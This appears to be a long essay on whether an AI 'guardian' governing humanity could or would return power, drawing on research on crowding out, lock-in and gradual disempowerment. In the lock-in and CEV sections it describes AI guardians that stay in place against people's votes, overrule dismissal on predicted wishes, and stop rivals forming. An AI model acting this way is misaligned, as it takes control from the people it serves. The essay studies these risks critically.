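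Cardenas and colleagues conclude that regulation drove out concern for the group, an effect economists call crowding out. The evidence that the limit did harm, rather than just failing to help, is weaker than it looks. Average collecting did not rise above its old level, and measured restraint fell largely because the threat of a fine reduced the amount a selfish person would collect. Earnings in the regulated groups dropped from 403 pesos a round to 366, but at those odds of inspection, fines alone would account for about 20 of the 37 pesos lost. One of the five groups also became far more restrained under the limit and was earning 641 pesos a round by the end. Earnings in the other four fell from 373 to 296, so something did go wrong for them, but it is hard to draw firm conclusions from four groups selected after the results were known.

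A capable guardian would enforce its rules much better than this. In experiments in the 1990s, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer studied an arrangement that did work. Players could contribute to a common benefit or keep their money, and the experimenters reassigned the winnings at random so that nobody could gain by being selfish. Contributions rose, but when the players returned to the ordinary game, groups that had played under this arrangement cooperated less than groups that had never had it. This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to a guardian that governs well and then leaves, although the arrangement lasted only part of one experiment.

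*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied the effect of introducing and then withdrawing a fine at private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind with the children when parents arrived after closing time. The study recorded late arrivals at ten centres for four weeks, and then six of them began charging 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. These six centres had averaged 8 late arrivals a week each before the fine, and they averaged 16 while it was in force. After twelve weeks they cancelled the fine, and over the next four weeks the average was nearly 19. Lateness hardly changed in the four centres that never had a fine.

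A popular explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a purchase, and that parents no longer felt guilty about being late. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer a different explanation. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so before the fine they did not know whether being late too often might get their child expelled. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and they still knew this after the centres cancelled the fine.

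This second explanation is more troubling for a guardianship, because people who feel less guilty might recover their sense of duty, whereas the belief that failure has mild consequences is true. A guardian that charged for rescues could also teach people that failure has mild consequences.

Gneezy and Rustichini followed the parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, far too short a time to show that the change was permanent. The effect may also depend on the setting. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to people in an online survey and found that a fine made them expect to be late less often. They did not find the expected change in moral judgements of lateness. But people can easily say in a survey that they would be punctual, whereas the Haifa study recorded how often parents were actually late.

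### When outside rules help

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000), in *Crowding out Citizenship*, argues that the effect of an outside rule depends on how people experience it. She draws on a review by Bruno Frey and Reto Jegen, who concluded that people lose motivation when they feel controlled by an intervention and gain it when they feel supported and freer to act. One of her examples is a survey in a Swiss region where officials wanted to bury nuclear waste. About 51 per cent of residents said they would accept the site in their community. When the interviewers added that parliament would pay everyone there substantial compensation, acceptance fell to 25 per cent.

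Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that local people run themselves. She and her colleagues collected thousands of cases and found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and more than 100 about how to share it. In many countries, national governments took over resources that villagers had managed for centuries. The agencies put in charge were weak and often corrupt, and could not control who used what. Resources that a community had looked after became, in practice, open to anyone.

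An aligned guardian would be neither weak nor corrupt, so it might manage the fisheries very well, but Ostrom's deeper objection would still apply. She thinks that when experts design every rule, citizens come to believe that they act only for short-term gain and have nothing to contribute. They also lose the chance to experiment with rules and learn from the results, which is how the villagers gained most of their knowledge.

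But Ostrom still wants some outside authority. Many people are what she calls conditional cooperators, who do their share as long as others do theirs. They pay taxes more willingly, for instance, when they trust that their neighbours are paying too. Conditional cooperators need institutions that protect them from those who take without contributing. She also warns that small communities left entirely to themselves can become petty tyrannies. Her solution is a polycentric system, in which local, regional and national bodies overlap and each has some independence.

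Later experiments support her view that outside rules can help. *Institutions Influence Preferences* (Rodriguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas, 2008) analysed another shared-resource experiment and found that even low fines kept cooperation stable, because they stopped people retaliating against one another's violations. Cárdenas had also worked on the firewood experiment. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) found that the same policy increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it by vote than when the experimenters imposed it, even after allowing for differences between groups that did and did not vote for it.

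A guardian that enforced rules people had made for themselves would therefore probably do less damage than one that wrote the rules, even if the rules were identical. It might help, by assuring everyone that nobody was cheating. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people would still bother to make rules after decades under such an arrangement.

### Losing the wish to rule

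Some people want to be relieved of responsibility for their own choices, an attitude Buchanan named "parentalism" late in his career (Fraser Institute, *The Essential James Buchanan*, 2023). The term contrasts with paternalism, the wish to act as other people's parent. If Buchanan is right, some people would welcome a guardian from the first day, before protection had gradually softened their will as Tocqueville predicted.

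Others might stop wanting to govern because they cannot. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes its mind without choosing to or noticing, and sincerely no longer wants the grapes. People with no prospect of governing may likewise come to think that politics is squalid and that they are lucky to be rid of it, and they could find plenty of historical evidence for this view.

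Elster distinguishes preferences that people adapt to their circumstances from those they learn through experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and prefers the city, will probably still prefer it after moving away. An adaptive preference tends to change back when the circumstances do. If a protected people were uninterested in ruling only because they could not rule, their interest should return soon after self-government became a real option, which would be encouraging for anyone hoping for a handover.

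Evidence from new democracies suggests that the wish to govern grows more slowly than that. *On the Endogeneity of Political Preferences* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, 2015) used about 380,000 survey responses collected in 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. It compared people interviewed in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time, and found that support for democracy increased with experience of it. About eight and a half more years of democracy made as much difference as having a secondary rather than a primary education. Because countries became democratic at different times, the study could separate this effect from the effect of age.

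A people that had just taken over from a guardian would have no experience of self-government, and its support for it would be weakest when its officials were least competent. In Bhutan, the king introduced elections although many of his subjects did not want them.

Experience of democracy alone may not be enough to build support for it, either. Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues studied more than 110 countries in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* and also found that people who had lived longer under democracy supported it more. But the effect came almost entirely from democracies that had delivered benefits such as economic growth, peace, honest government and good public services.

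This makes it harder to solve the Samaritan's dilemma by letting people fail. Allowing failures gives people a reason to prepare, but it also makes their government look bad, which may weaken their wish to govern. If the guardian rescues the government discreetly, people may come to like self-government without becoming good at it. A guardian could try to keep early failures small and early successes visible, perhaps by returning easier tasks first. Even then, people would compare their new government with the guardian's, whereas most people in these surveys had known only human governments.

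The surveys also measure approval, which takes less effort than participation. Someone can strongly support democracy and still never attend a meeting. Approval and participation may be related, but a self-governing people needs some members to stand for office and read the accounts, and the surveys do not show how many would.

### What a contented people proves

Suppose that after two centuries of guardianship nearly everyone says they are happy with it. One view is that this is real consent, because these people are adults who know their own lives and nobody has threatened them. Anyone who overrules them for the sake of their freedom is claiming to know their interests better than they do, which is the claim that opponents of guardianship usually reject. Handing over work one dislikes, such as boiler repair, is also normal, and few people feel oppressed because they never learned to do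 it themselves.

A defender of this view can also use the evidence about democracy. People may support democracy partly because they grew up with it, but we don't usually conclude that their support is worthless. It would therefore be inconsistent to dismiss a protected people's preference for its guardian simply because the guardianship helped to produce it.

The opposing view is that contentment produced by protection cannot justify the protection. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and becomes its conservator, like someone a court appoints to make decisions for a person judged unable to make them. People could then submit, or insist on deciding for themselves and get worse results. Krook compares those who submit to the "happy slaves" of the American South, where slaveholders such as George Fitzhugh claimed that enslaved people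 were contented and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Krook replies that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy and that captives are never truly happy.

Krook's comparison with slavery supports less than he wants it to. The claims that enslaved people were happy came from slaveholders, who profited from them. Most enslaved people were miserable, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, explained that they sang most when they were most unhappy. A people under an aligned guardian might really be happy, and no one would need to lie about it. Krook's case then depends on the claim that autonomy matters more than any benefit that could replace it, which he states as an assumption. Many people share it, but the history of slavery gives those who don't no reason to think that a well-treated and truly contented people has been harmed in the same way.

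The argument from consent is also weaker when people have known no alternative. Citizens of democracies can compare their governments with others, vote for parties that promise something different, and in some cases remember living under a dictatorship, so their support has survived some exposure to alternatives. People born under a guardian that has ruled for two centuries have no other government to compare it with, and may not know that they could refuse it. Their contentment is good evidence that their lives are pleasant, but much weaker evidence that they would choose the same arrangement if they knew what governing themselves was like. That evidence would be weaker still if someone had designed them to accept their rulers.

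Elster's contrast between adaptation and learning suggests a better test, which is whether people still prefer the guardian after governing some part of their own affairs for a time. If they do, their choice is informed and would be hard to dismiss as sour grapes. A short trial would be unfair, since support for self-government takes years to grow and beginners tend to govern badly. The first generation under a guardian could make the comparison from memory, but their great-grandchildren would have to spend years governing something themselves, and agree to do so before they particularly wanted to.

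## What could keep a guardian in place for good

A people could try self-government, decide that they prefer it, and still find that their guardian stays. Something might stop the guardian from stepping down even after it has decided to, or it might be able to leave at any time but never decide to. People living under it might not notice the difference, but it matters to anyone who wants the guardianship to end. People may be able to persuade a guardian that chooses to stay, but the only way to avoid one that can't leave is to take care when building it.

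### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and only a much smaller range of outcomes is at all likely afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change, so a guardianship could be locked in even if the guardian rewrote its laws every decade, as long as people were very unlikely ever to get the final say back. Self-government could be locked in too. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve various goals, including that future decisions be made democratically.

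In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay about how events this century could shape the very long run, the philosopher William MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state nobody can escape. In many of the cases that worry him, those in power could change things but never do.

### Holding to one goal for millions of years

Rulers who wanted to control the distant future used to fail because they died, their successors wanted other things, and their instructions didn't cover situations they had never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could remove all these obstacles. An institution could store an AI that understood the law's purpose and ask it about new cases, instead of relying on a written law. Digital error correction could keep the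 stored AI exact for millions or even billions of years, and copies elsewhere would survive any local accident. AIs could also replace the institution's clerks and soldiers, who have desires of their own.

Storing a goal perfectly does not guarantee that a working AI will keep pursuing it. The AI has to keep learning, and if its values are closely connected to its habits of thought, as people's seem to be, learning may change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original AI whenever an important or unfamiliar decision comes up. The institution could start several copies, brief them differently and let them argue. It could also regularly reset the AIs that do routine work, and take a majority vote among many AIs with slightly different backgrounds.

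Voting works well against random errors. If each of eleven AIs independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, a majority will misjudge it only about 3 times in 10,000. But voting does nothing about an error that all eleven share. Wei Dai raised a similar problem in a comment on the report's summary, imagining a civilisation permanently committed to producing as much pleasure as possible, whose AIs share a flaw in their reasoning. One of them finds an argument for a more efficient method, the flaw makes the argument convincing, and the civilisation ends up producing something other than pleasure. Finnveden broadly agreed, and replied that a civilisation can make its reasoning more reliable by repeating it under different conditions and having many people and AIs review it.

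The copies of a guardian AI might all share a slight tendency to underestimate how well people would govern. Every copy would then make the same mistake at every review, and people who never got to govern could never prove the estimate wrong.

The institution would also have to survive outside threats. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it must keep its risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million a year. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with unchallenged economic and military power could probably last that long. It could keep copies of everything it needed across the planet, and use energy sources that would still work if dust from a natural disaster blocked sunlight for a few years. It could also monitor possible threats closely enough to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength or settling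 elsewhere in space. People want a guardian to prevent the first of these, but one that also prevented the other two would stop the civilisation it protects from creating a government strong enough to replace it or moving out of its reach.

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one. They allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could never change. They also say it would pursue its goal only until outsiders stopped it or the goal itself required it to stop. An AI whose goal was to hand over power after 200 years would therefore do so as reliably as another AI would keep power if that were its goal. Their argument shows that a badly chosen instruction could last as long as a good one, but it doesn't rule out a guardian that leaves.

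### An AI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill describes how a government could use these methods to make a constitution permanent. He supposes that one power dominates the world, which might be a country, an alliance, a company or a world government. It would take four steps:

1. It aligns an AGI so that the AGI understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Or all military and police robots might obey the constitution, consult the AGI in doubtful cases and stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties.
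3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it restarts the original AGI to check that they still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Countries that did not dominate the world could do the same at home, or sign a treaty that the robots on both sides would enforce.

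An AGI that ran the country would be a ruling guardian. One that enforced only a short constitution, such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction, would be closer to a backstop guardian and could leave most of government to people. In both cases, if its constitution lets people amend it or dismiss the AGI, the AGI will defend that right against anyone who tries to take it away.

The check against the original is the step most likely to trap people. Suppose that after 300 years the working guardian concludes that its people are ready to govern themselves, and that the founders should have provided for this. The original AGI could see that conclusion as the drift it is supposed to catch. It might accept all the evidence that people had become capable, but its goal is to enforce the text. If the text provides no way to end the guardianship, the evidence gives the original no reason to allow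 one, and it will stop the working guardian from leaving. This is the clearest example among these arguments of a guardian that cannot leave, but the founders could avoid it by including a way to end the guardianship in the text.

A guardianship could also become permanent without anyone planning it. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government lasts for ever depends on how its risk of losing power changes. If the risk is 5 per cent in every period, the government is more likely than not to fall by the end of the fourteenth period, about 164,000 years after it started. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each period, the government has about a 90 per cent chance of never falling.

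An aligned guardian could become permanent through a series of reasonable extensions, even if it didn't want power for its own sake. MacAskill points out that giving up power can seem morally reckless to anyone who fears what might come next, such as a fascist regime. A guardian that took charge for a ten-year emergency would face a similar worry at every review, and each time its people would have gone longer without governing themselves. It might therefore never decide that it should leave, though it could do so after any review.

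### People designed to approve

So far, each generation has been born with the same abilities as earlier ones and without its parents' opinions. Either could change if people were able to design their successors.

MacAskill thinks that after AGI most new beings will probably be AIs, whose makers will choose their preferences, and that people will eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. The citizens of a future dictatorship would then probably support it sincerely, because somebody had designed them to, rather than secretly hating it as in the usual picture of a dystopia. He adds that a government that knew its citizens would never rebel would not need to watch them.

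This could happen without a dictator. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on new people whose elders have not fixed their opinions for them. Parents who each chose a slightly more contented and agreeable child could end that process without meaning to.

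Even if an aligned guardian did no designing itself, it would have to decide whether to let parents design their children's preferences. If it followed people's wishes, it would presumably let parents choose, even if after several generations nobody was left who would ever want to govern. An adaptive preference, which people form in response to their circumstances, may fade when those circumstances change, but a designed one might not. The guardian would then stay in place because nobody would ask it to leave, even though it still could.

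Adults might also be able to redesign themselves. MacAskill imagines a religious believer who chooses to be unshakeably certain, and someone who chooses to want to obey a teacher and to never lose that desire. He thinks social pressure could make such choices common. A people grateful to its guardian might make its trust permanent in the same way.

Much longer lives could make a guardian's rule less permanent. If ordinary people stopped dying, some of them would remember governing before the guardian took over, so their experience would not disappear after a few generations, though they might no longer want to use it. MacAskill worries about the opposite effect among powerful people, who could keep their power and their values indefinitely if they stopped dying.

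### Why permanence may be harder than it looks

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any power could keep its values and its control for ever. He gives his reasons in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on Overcoming Bias of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which made an earlier version of the argument that a power could do this.

Hanson argues that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a lot. Software does not die of old age either, but it "consistently rots". Immortality also does not let anyone take over the world, since many immortal powers could go on competing. Of the scenarios MacAskill offers, Hanson thinks only "foom", in which a single AI very quickly outgrows everyone else, might lead to such a takeover, and he is sceptical of it. He adds that even a power that controlled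 Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

A billion years is too long a wait to reassure anyone who hopes to see self-government return. Doubts about foom, a sudden runaway growth in an AI's abilities, mainly concern how a guardian could come to power, but a guardianship might begin by agreement instead. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could last for millions of years, assuming that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up.

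A more serious objection is that the AI could fail as the world around it changes, as old software does. Restarting the original AI would prevent the changes that organisations undergo partly because their staff change. But an AI built in 2100 and restarted in 2900 might not know how to apply its instructions to things its makers had never heard of, even if the copy were exact. Finnveden and colleagues say an institution could avoid such cases by going to the extreme of halting philosophy, or even technological progress, but a guardian that did this would hardly be acting for its people's good.

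Even if Hanson is right that no guardianship can last for ever, people might not be able to govern themselves again when it ends. A decaying guardian could fail without warning, when its people are least able to replace it.

Hanson also objects to MacAskill's remedies. MacAskill wanted a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which people would be safe from calamity and could work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He also suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to carry out these remedies could itself fix the world's values, probably much faster than competition would. MacAskill partly anticipated this with his "lock-in paradox", that people must lock in some institutions to avoid a more thorough lock-in of values. A backstop guardian would be such a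 power, and people might find it very hard to change, even though it would protect their freedom to change everything else.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control without any single power taking over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It suggests that these institutions' need for people may matter even more. A state that depends on its citizens' work, taxes and military service has to keep enough of them educated, healthy and willing. Even a totalitarian ruler needs human guards, who may refuse an order.

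AI could remove a state's need for its citizens. A state that taxed AI companies would depend less on having productive citizens, and machine soldiers would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, so they need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Elections might continue under AI, but politicians would increasingly rely on it to write, carry out and interpret the laws, and the state would risk less by ignoring voters.

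A guardian could become permanent without anyone intending it. Companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose out to those that hand control to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they also have less reason to train for it, so human skill can start to decline before the AI is ready. Some remedies create new problems. For example, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would give people money to spend, but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

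The comparison with oil states supports only part of this. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions people build while they have bargaining power can survive after those people lose some of it. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed nothing from its citizens.

An aligned guardian would treat people well whether or not it needed them, but once it stopped needing them, they would lose their means of putting pressure on it. A strike has no effect if nobody needs the work, and a guardian with its own machines would not need the obedience that Mill's despot depended on. Without bargaining power, people might be unable to make a guardian leave, but that is no reason to think an aligned guardian would be unable or unwilling to go.

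The argument is more troubling for a backstop guardian. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose control through many small changes that each seemed worthwhile, even if every AI did what its owners asked. A backstop guardian might decide that no single change justified stepping in. People could then gradually lose control of their own governments to ordinary AI systems, even though the guardian had kept them safe.

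### A right to withdraw that nobody can use

Even if the law let people dismiss their guardian by a majority vote, and the guardian would obey, they might be unable to use that right. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can keep formal authority after they have lost any real influence. On their account, even large-scale delegation becomes a permanent loss of control only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence, such as replacing the AI or revising the arrangements. A people with little influence today may therefore still have good prospects of recovering it.

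Without a working alternative, people might keep a guardian even if they would be better off governing themselves in the long run. Suppose life under the guardian is worth 100 a year to people, and life under a well-run government of their own would be worth 120, because they value governing themselves. But they have no courts, tax offices or trained officials, and putting these in place would take 20 years, during which life would be worth only 40 a year. People would lose 60 a year for 20 years, or 1,200 in all, and then gain 20 a year. They would not break even until 80 years after voting to remove the guardian, when most of the voters would be dead. Each generation might therefore vote to keep it.

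If people already ran most of their institutions, the change might take only 5 years, with life worth 80 meanwhile. They would lose 100 in total and break even 10 years after the vote. People have the same legal right in both cases, but only those who already have working institutions can expect to benefit from using it.

The guardian could also make it easier for people to withdraw. If it kept hospitals and food supplies running during the 20 years of building, so that life was worth 90 instead of 40, people would break even after 30 years instead of 80. If it stopped running them overnight, many people could die. Whether people can use their right to withdraw may therefore depend on how much the guardian helps them, which depends on what it is aligned with.

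### A guardian told to leave

A guardian that follows people's present wishes is able and willing to step down, but people may never ask it to. They may be content, they may fear the transition, or someone may have designed them to approve of the guardian. The guardian would not prepare them to govern themselves unless they asked for that too.

The guardian would also need a rule for what counts as being told to go. If 55 per cent of people voted for it to go and the other 45 per cent were terrified of losing it, the instruction to follow people's wishes would not settle what it should do. Its influence on those wishes is a harder problem. A guardian that teaches children, or merely answers everyone's questions, affects what people want even if it tries not to. When it then does what they want, it is partly following its own earlier influence. Guardianship could become permanent this way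 without either the people or the guardian intending it.

A guardian that promotes people's welfare will leave only if it expects them to be better off without it. If it measures welfare by health, safety and comfort, it will nearly always expect to do better than people would on their own, so it will choose to stay even if everyone asks it to leave. Even small risks count heavily over a long period. If self-government carried a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that people could not recover from, the chance of at least one within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent. A guardian that could prevent all such disasters would treat that risk as a strong reason to stay.

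A guardian that acted on its own judgment of what was good for people might leave if it thought self-government was a large part of what made their lives good. In the example above, where self-government is worth 120 and the guardianship 100, it could want to leave more than people wanted it to. If it cared about later generations as much as living ones, it would accept 80 years of net losses for the gains that followed, while a guardian that followed present wishes would stay because the voters wanted it to. Its decision would depend on how highly it valued self-government, and people who disagreed with its estimate could not overrule it. It might also compromise by becoming a backstop guardian.

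### Following the wishes of wiser people

A guardian could also follow the wishes people would have if they were wiser. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed an early version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He presented it as unfinished and said he might abandon it within a year. In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

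Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to the whole of humanity. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agreed and leave options open where it could not predict people's future choices.

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to "Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny." He thinks CEV would gradually turn into direct voting, without a fixed date or a separate test. The AI would give some weight to people's present decisions, but could overrule them if their future selves would be horrified by the result. As people grew wiser, their decisions would come closer to what they would want on reflection, and the AI would have less reason to overrule them, until eventually their votes could decide the outcome.

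Yudkowsky intended CEV to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", not to last for ever. He guessed that people would want it to give civilisation emergency first aid without doing humanity's work or deciding its future. If people's extrapolated wishes were against having such a system, it would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down in an orderly way.

This guardian would leave when people told it to if it predicted that wiser versions of them would agree. It might even withdraw before anyone asked, because Yudkowsky wanted it to look for future regrets and act on them early, which is an advantage over a guardian that waits for instructions. If protection were keeping people in the permanent childhood that Tocqueville feared, their wiser selves would presumably object, and the guardian would have to change its behaviour.

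Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would act on its prediction of what people would want if they were wiser. A real vote to dismiss it would not be binding, because it might predict that people would regret the decision. Yudkowsky says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering in other people's lives. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI. That is reasonable if the AI predicts well, but the people it overruled would find it very hard to check whether it does. The same AI would judge both what wiser people wanted and whether real people had become wise enough to vote. Yudkowsky also guessed that a CEV would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, since they ought to work out their own philosophies. He considered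 appointing a "Last Judge" who could inspect the predicted outcome and stop the project, but only before the AI was set irrevocably in motion.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could also lead to lock-in. Yudkowsky guessed that people would replace it with a system that had a bill of rights, which might bind every later system for ever, even if people changed their minds. If those rights included protection by a guardian, a guardian that had stayed because wiser people wanted it to would no longer be able to leave.

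Whose wishes the AI extrapolates also matters. Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive at the time and let their extrapolated wishes determine whom to include later. If the AI kept consulting only that first population, nobody could change its answer by designing more docile descendants, but it would be governing the living by the wishes of the dead. If it consulted the living instead, and someone had designed them to love their guardian, the wiser selves it extrapolated from them might love it too.

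## How children, adults under legal guardianship and captive-bred animals regain independence

If an AI guardian steps down, the people it protected have to manage without it. No civilisation has ever been in that position, but smaller cases are common. Children leave overprotective parents, courts sometimes end an adult's guardianship, and conservationists release animals raised in captivity. In each case, researchers have some idea of what the ward lacked and what helped.

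### Overprotected children

Overparenting, or helicopter parenting, means giving children much more help, protection and control than their age calls for. *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms* (Zhang and Ji, 2023) attributes it to parents' wish to ensure their children's success and spare them obstacles, which makes these parents a fair comparison for an aligned guardian. The paper combined 52 studies of 20,357 sons and daughters, aged about 20 on average. Those with more protective parents tended to be more depressed (a correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and more anxious (0.14). *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 44 studies and found correlations of 0.20 for depression and 0.16 for anxiety.

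These relationships are weak. Even a correlation of 0.20 means that overparenting accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in depression among young people. Depression is also a poor measure of whether someone can live independently. *Parenting in Overdrive* (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024) examines outcomes more closely related to independence. Across 53 studies, young adults with helicopter parents had less belief in their ability to succeed, weaker self-regulation and more trouble adjusting to academic work.

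It is also unclear what causes what. About 83 per cent of the studies in Hu and colleagues' analysis measured parents and children only once, and most relied on grown children's accounts of their parents. An unhappy student may remember ordinary parents as intrusive. Parents may also hover because their child is already struggling, and Zhang and Ji cite a study in which young adults' distress predicted later overparenting.

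Studies that follow the same people over time have found mixed effects of helicopter parenting. In *Helicopter Parenting and Youth Affective Well-Being*, adolescents whose parents had hovered more than usual did not have worse moods four weeks later, though they felt very slightly less free to make their own choices. *The longitudinal relationship between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms among university students* reports that Chinese students who described more helicopter parenting later had more symptoms of depression. The second study compares different students with each other, and their families may have differed in many other ways.

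Overprotection doesn't always make people unhappy. In the non-Western samples, Hu and colleagues found that overparenting was associated with slightly higher life satisfaction (a correlation of 0.15), perhaps because children there saw close involvement as a sign of care. A people that thought of its guardian as family might feel the same way. Their satisfaction would be good for them, but it would be little evidence of whether they could run their own affairs.

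Experiments give better evidence of cause. Sierksma and Brummelman (2025), in *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, gave puzzles to 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine. In the first experiment, a computer told every child after six puzzles that three answers were right and three wrong, whatever the child had answered. It then said a researcher had decided the child needed the correct answer to the next puzzle, a hint, or no help. Across three similar experiments, children who got help rated their ability about 0.3 points lower on a six-point scale than children who got none, and rated their need for help 0.7 to 0.8 points higher.

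Giving children hints lowered their opinion of their own ability as much as giving them answers did. But in the Turkish school trial, a chatbot that gave hints avoided the harm to learning that an ordinary chatbot caused. A guardian that gave hints might therefore preserve people's skills but still leave them convinced that they needed its help.

The harm was limited. Two of the experiments also measured whether children took on hard tasks and how long they persisted. In one, helped children chose easier tasks afterwards but did not give up sooner. The other, run online during the pandemic, found few effects of any kind. The children had not asked for help, and they were told that an adult thought they needed it. Sierksma and Brummelman suggest testing whether help that children ask for is less discouraging. If it is, a guardian could avoid some of the damage by waiting for people to ask.

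Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), a promising remedy for overprotection, treats the parents of anxious children. According to *Comparison of the effectiveness of online supportive parenting intervention (SPACE)*, therapists see only the parents, usually for 10 to 12 weekly sessions. Parents learn to shield the child less, and to tell the child that they understand the fear and are confident the child can cope. *Frequency and Correlates of Fathers' Accommodation in Pediatric Anxiety Disorders* cites a randomised trial in which this worked as well as cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard talking treatment. So some wards improve when their guardians behave differently, without anyone training the wards.

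However, doing less for people does not automatically make them capable. *Efficacy of a Transitional Support Program Among Adolescent Patients* describes a randomised trial of a programme for teenagers with long-term illnesses. At the last follow-up, the programme group scored lower than the control group on dependence on their parents (16.1 against 18.5), but they were not significantly more independent. Only 19 of the 38 teenagers in the programme group were still answering these questions by then, so neither result is very secure.

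Children also become more capable just by growing up, while their parents age and eventually die, so even badly overprotected children tend to gain more control over their own lives. A civilisation can't count on the same process to make it independent of an AI guardian, because it doesn't mature on a biological schedule and the AI need not age.

### Whether passivity is learned

A familiar explanation for why wards stop trying is learned helplessness. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the 1960s experiments on dogs from which Steven Maier and Martin Seligman developed the idea. One group of dogs received electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, but could do nothing to stop them. A third group received no shocks. The experimenters then put all the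 dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping a low barrier. The first and third groups learned this easily, but the second did not. Maier and Seligman concluded that the dogs in the second group had learned that nothing they did mattered.

In 2016 they reversed this explanation. They proposed that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events, and that animals have to learn that they have control. Long exposure to shock strongly activates cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, and these cells release serotonin that suppresses attempts to escape. If an animal discovers that it can stop the shock, circuits at the front of its brain detect this and reduce the activity of those cells.

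The evidence for the brainstem's role is fairly strong. In rats, blocking the serotonin cells prevents passivity after uncontrollable shocks, and activating them with a drug causes passivity without any shock. The revised account also explains an old finding, which Maier and Seligman called immunisation, that animals that have once controlled a shock don't become passive after later shocks they can't control. The earlier experience changes how their brains respond. Not everyone has adopted the new account. A recent review, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, still describes helplessness as something animals learn.

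If the revised account of learned helplessness is right, a protected people would have less to unlearn than the term suggests. The passivity in the original experiments also wore off in two or three days without treatment. Comfort alone shouldn't cause it, since the revised account applies only to unpleasant events and life under an aligned guardian would mostly be pleasant. Maier and Seligman had earlier predicted that food would have the same effect as inescapable shock if it arrived whatever an animal did.

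People who had never brought a serious misfortune under control would lack the protection that such experience gives, so their first banking crisis or epidemic without the guardian might leave them passive when they needed to act. This is a long extrapolation from experiments on rats, and governments don't work like brains. But the experiments do suggest that a guardian that wanted people to cope without it should let them deal with some manageable trouble while it was still there.

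### Adults who ask a court for their rights back

When an American court finds that an adult can't make decisions, it can appoint a guardian to make them. Wood and Pogach (2018), in *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights*, call this a drastic intervention that transfers most of a person's fundamental rights to someone else and usually lasts for life. The ward loses the legal right to decide, but may have lost the ability to decide permanently, regained it, or had it all along.

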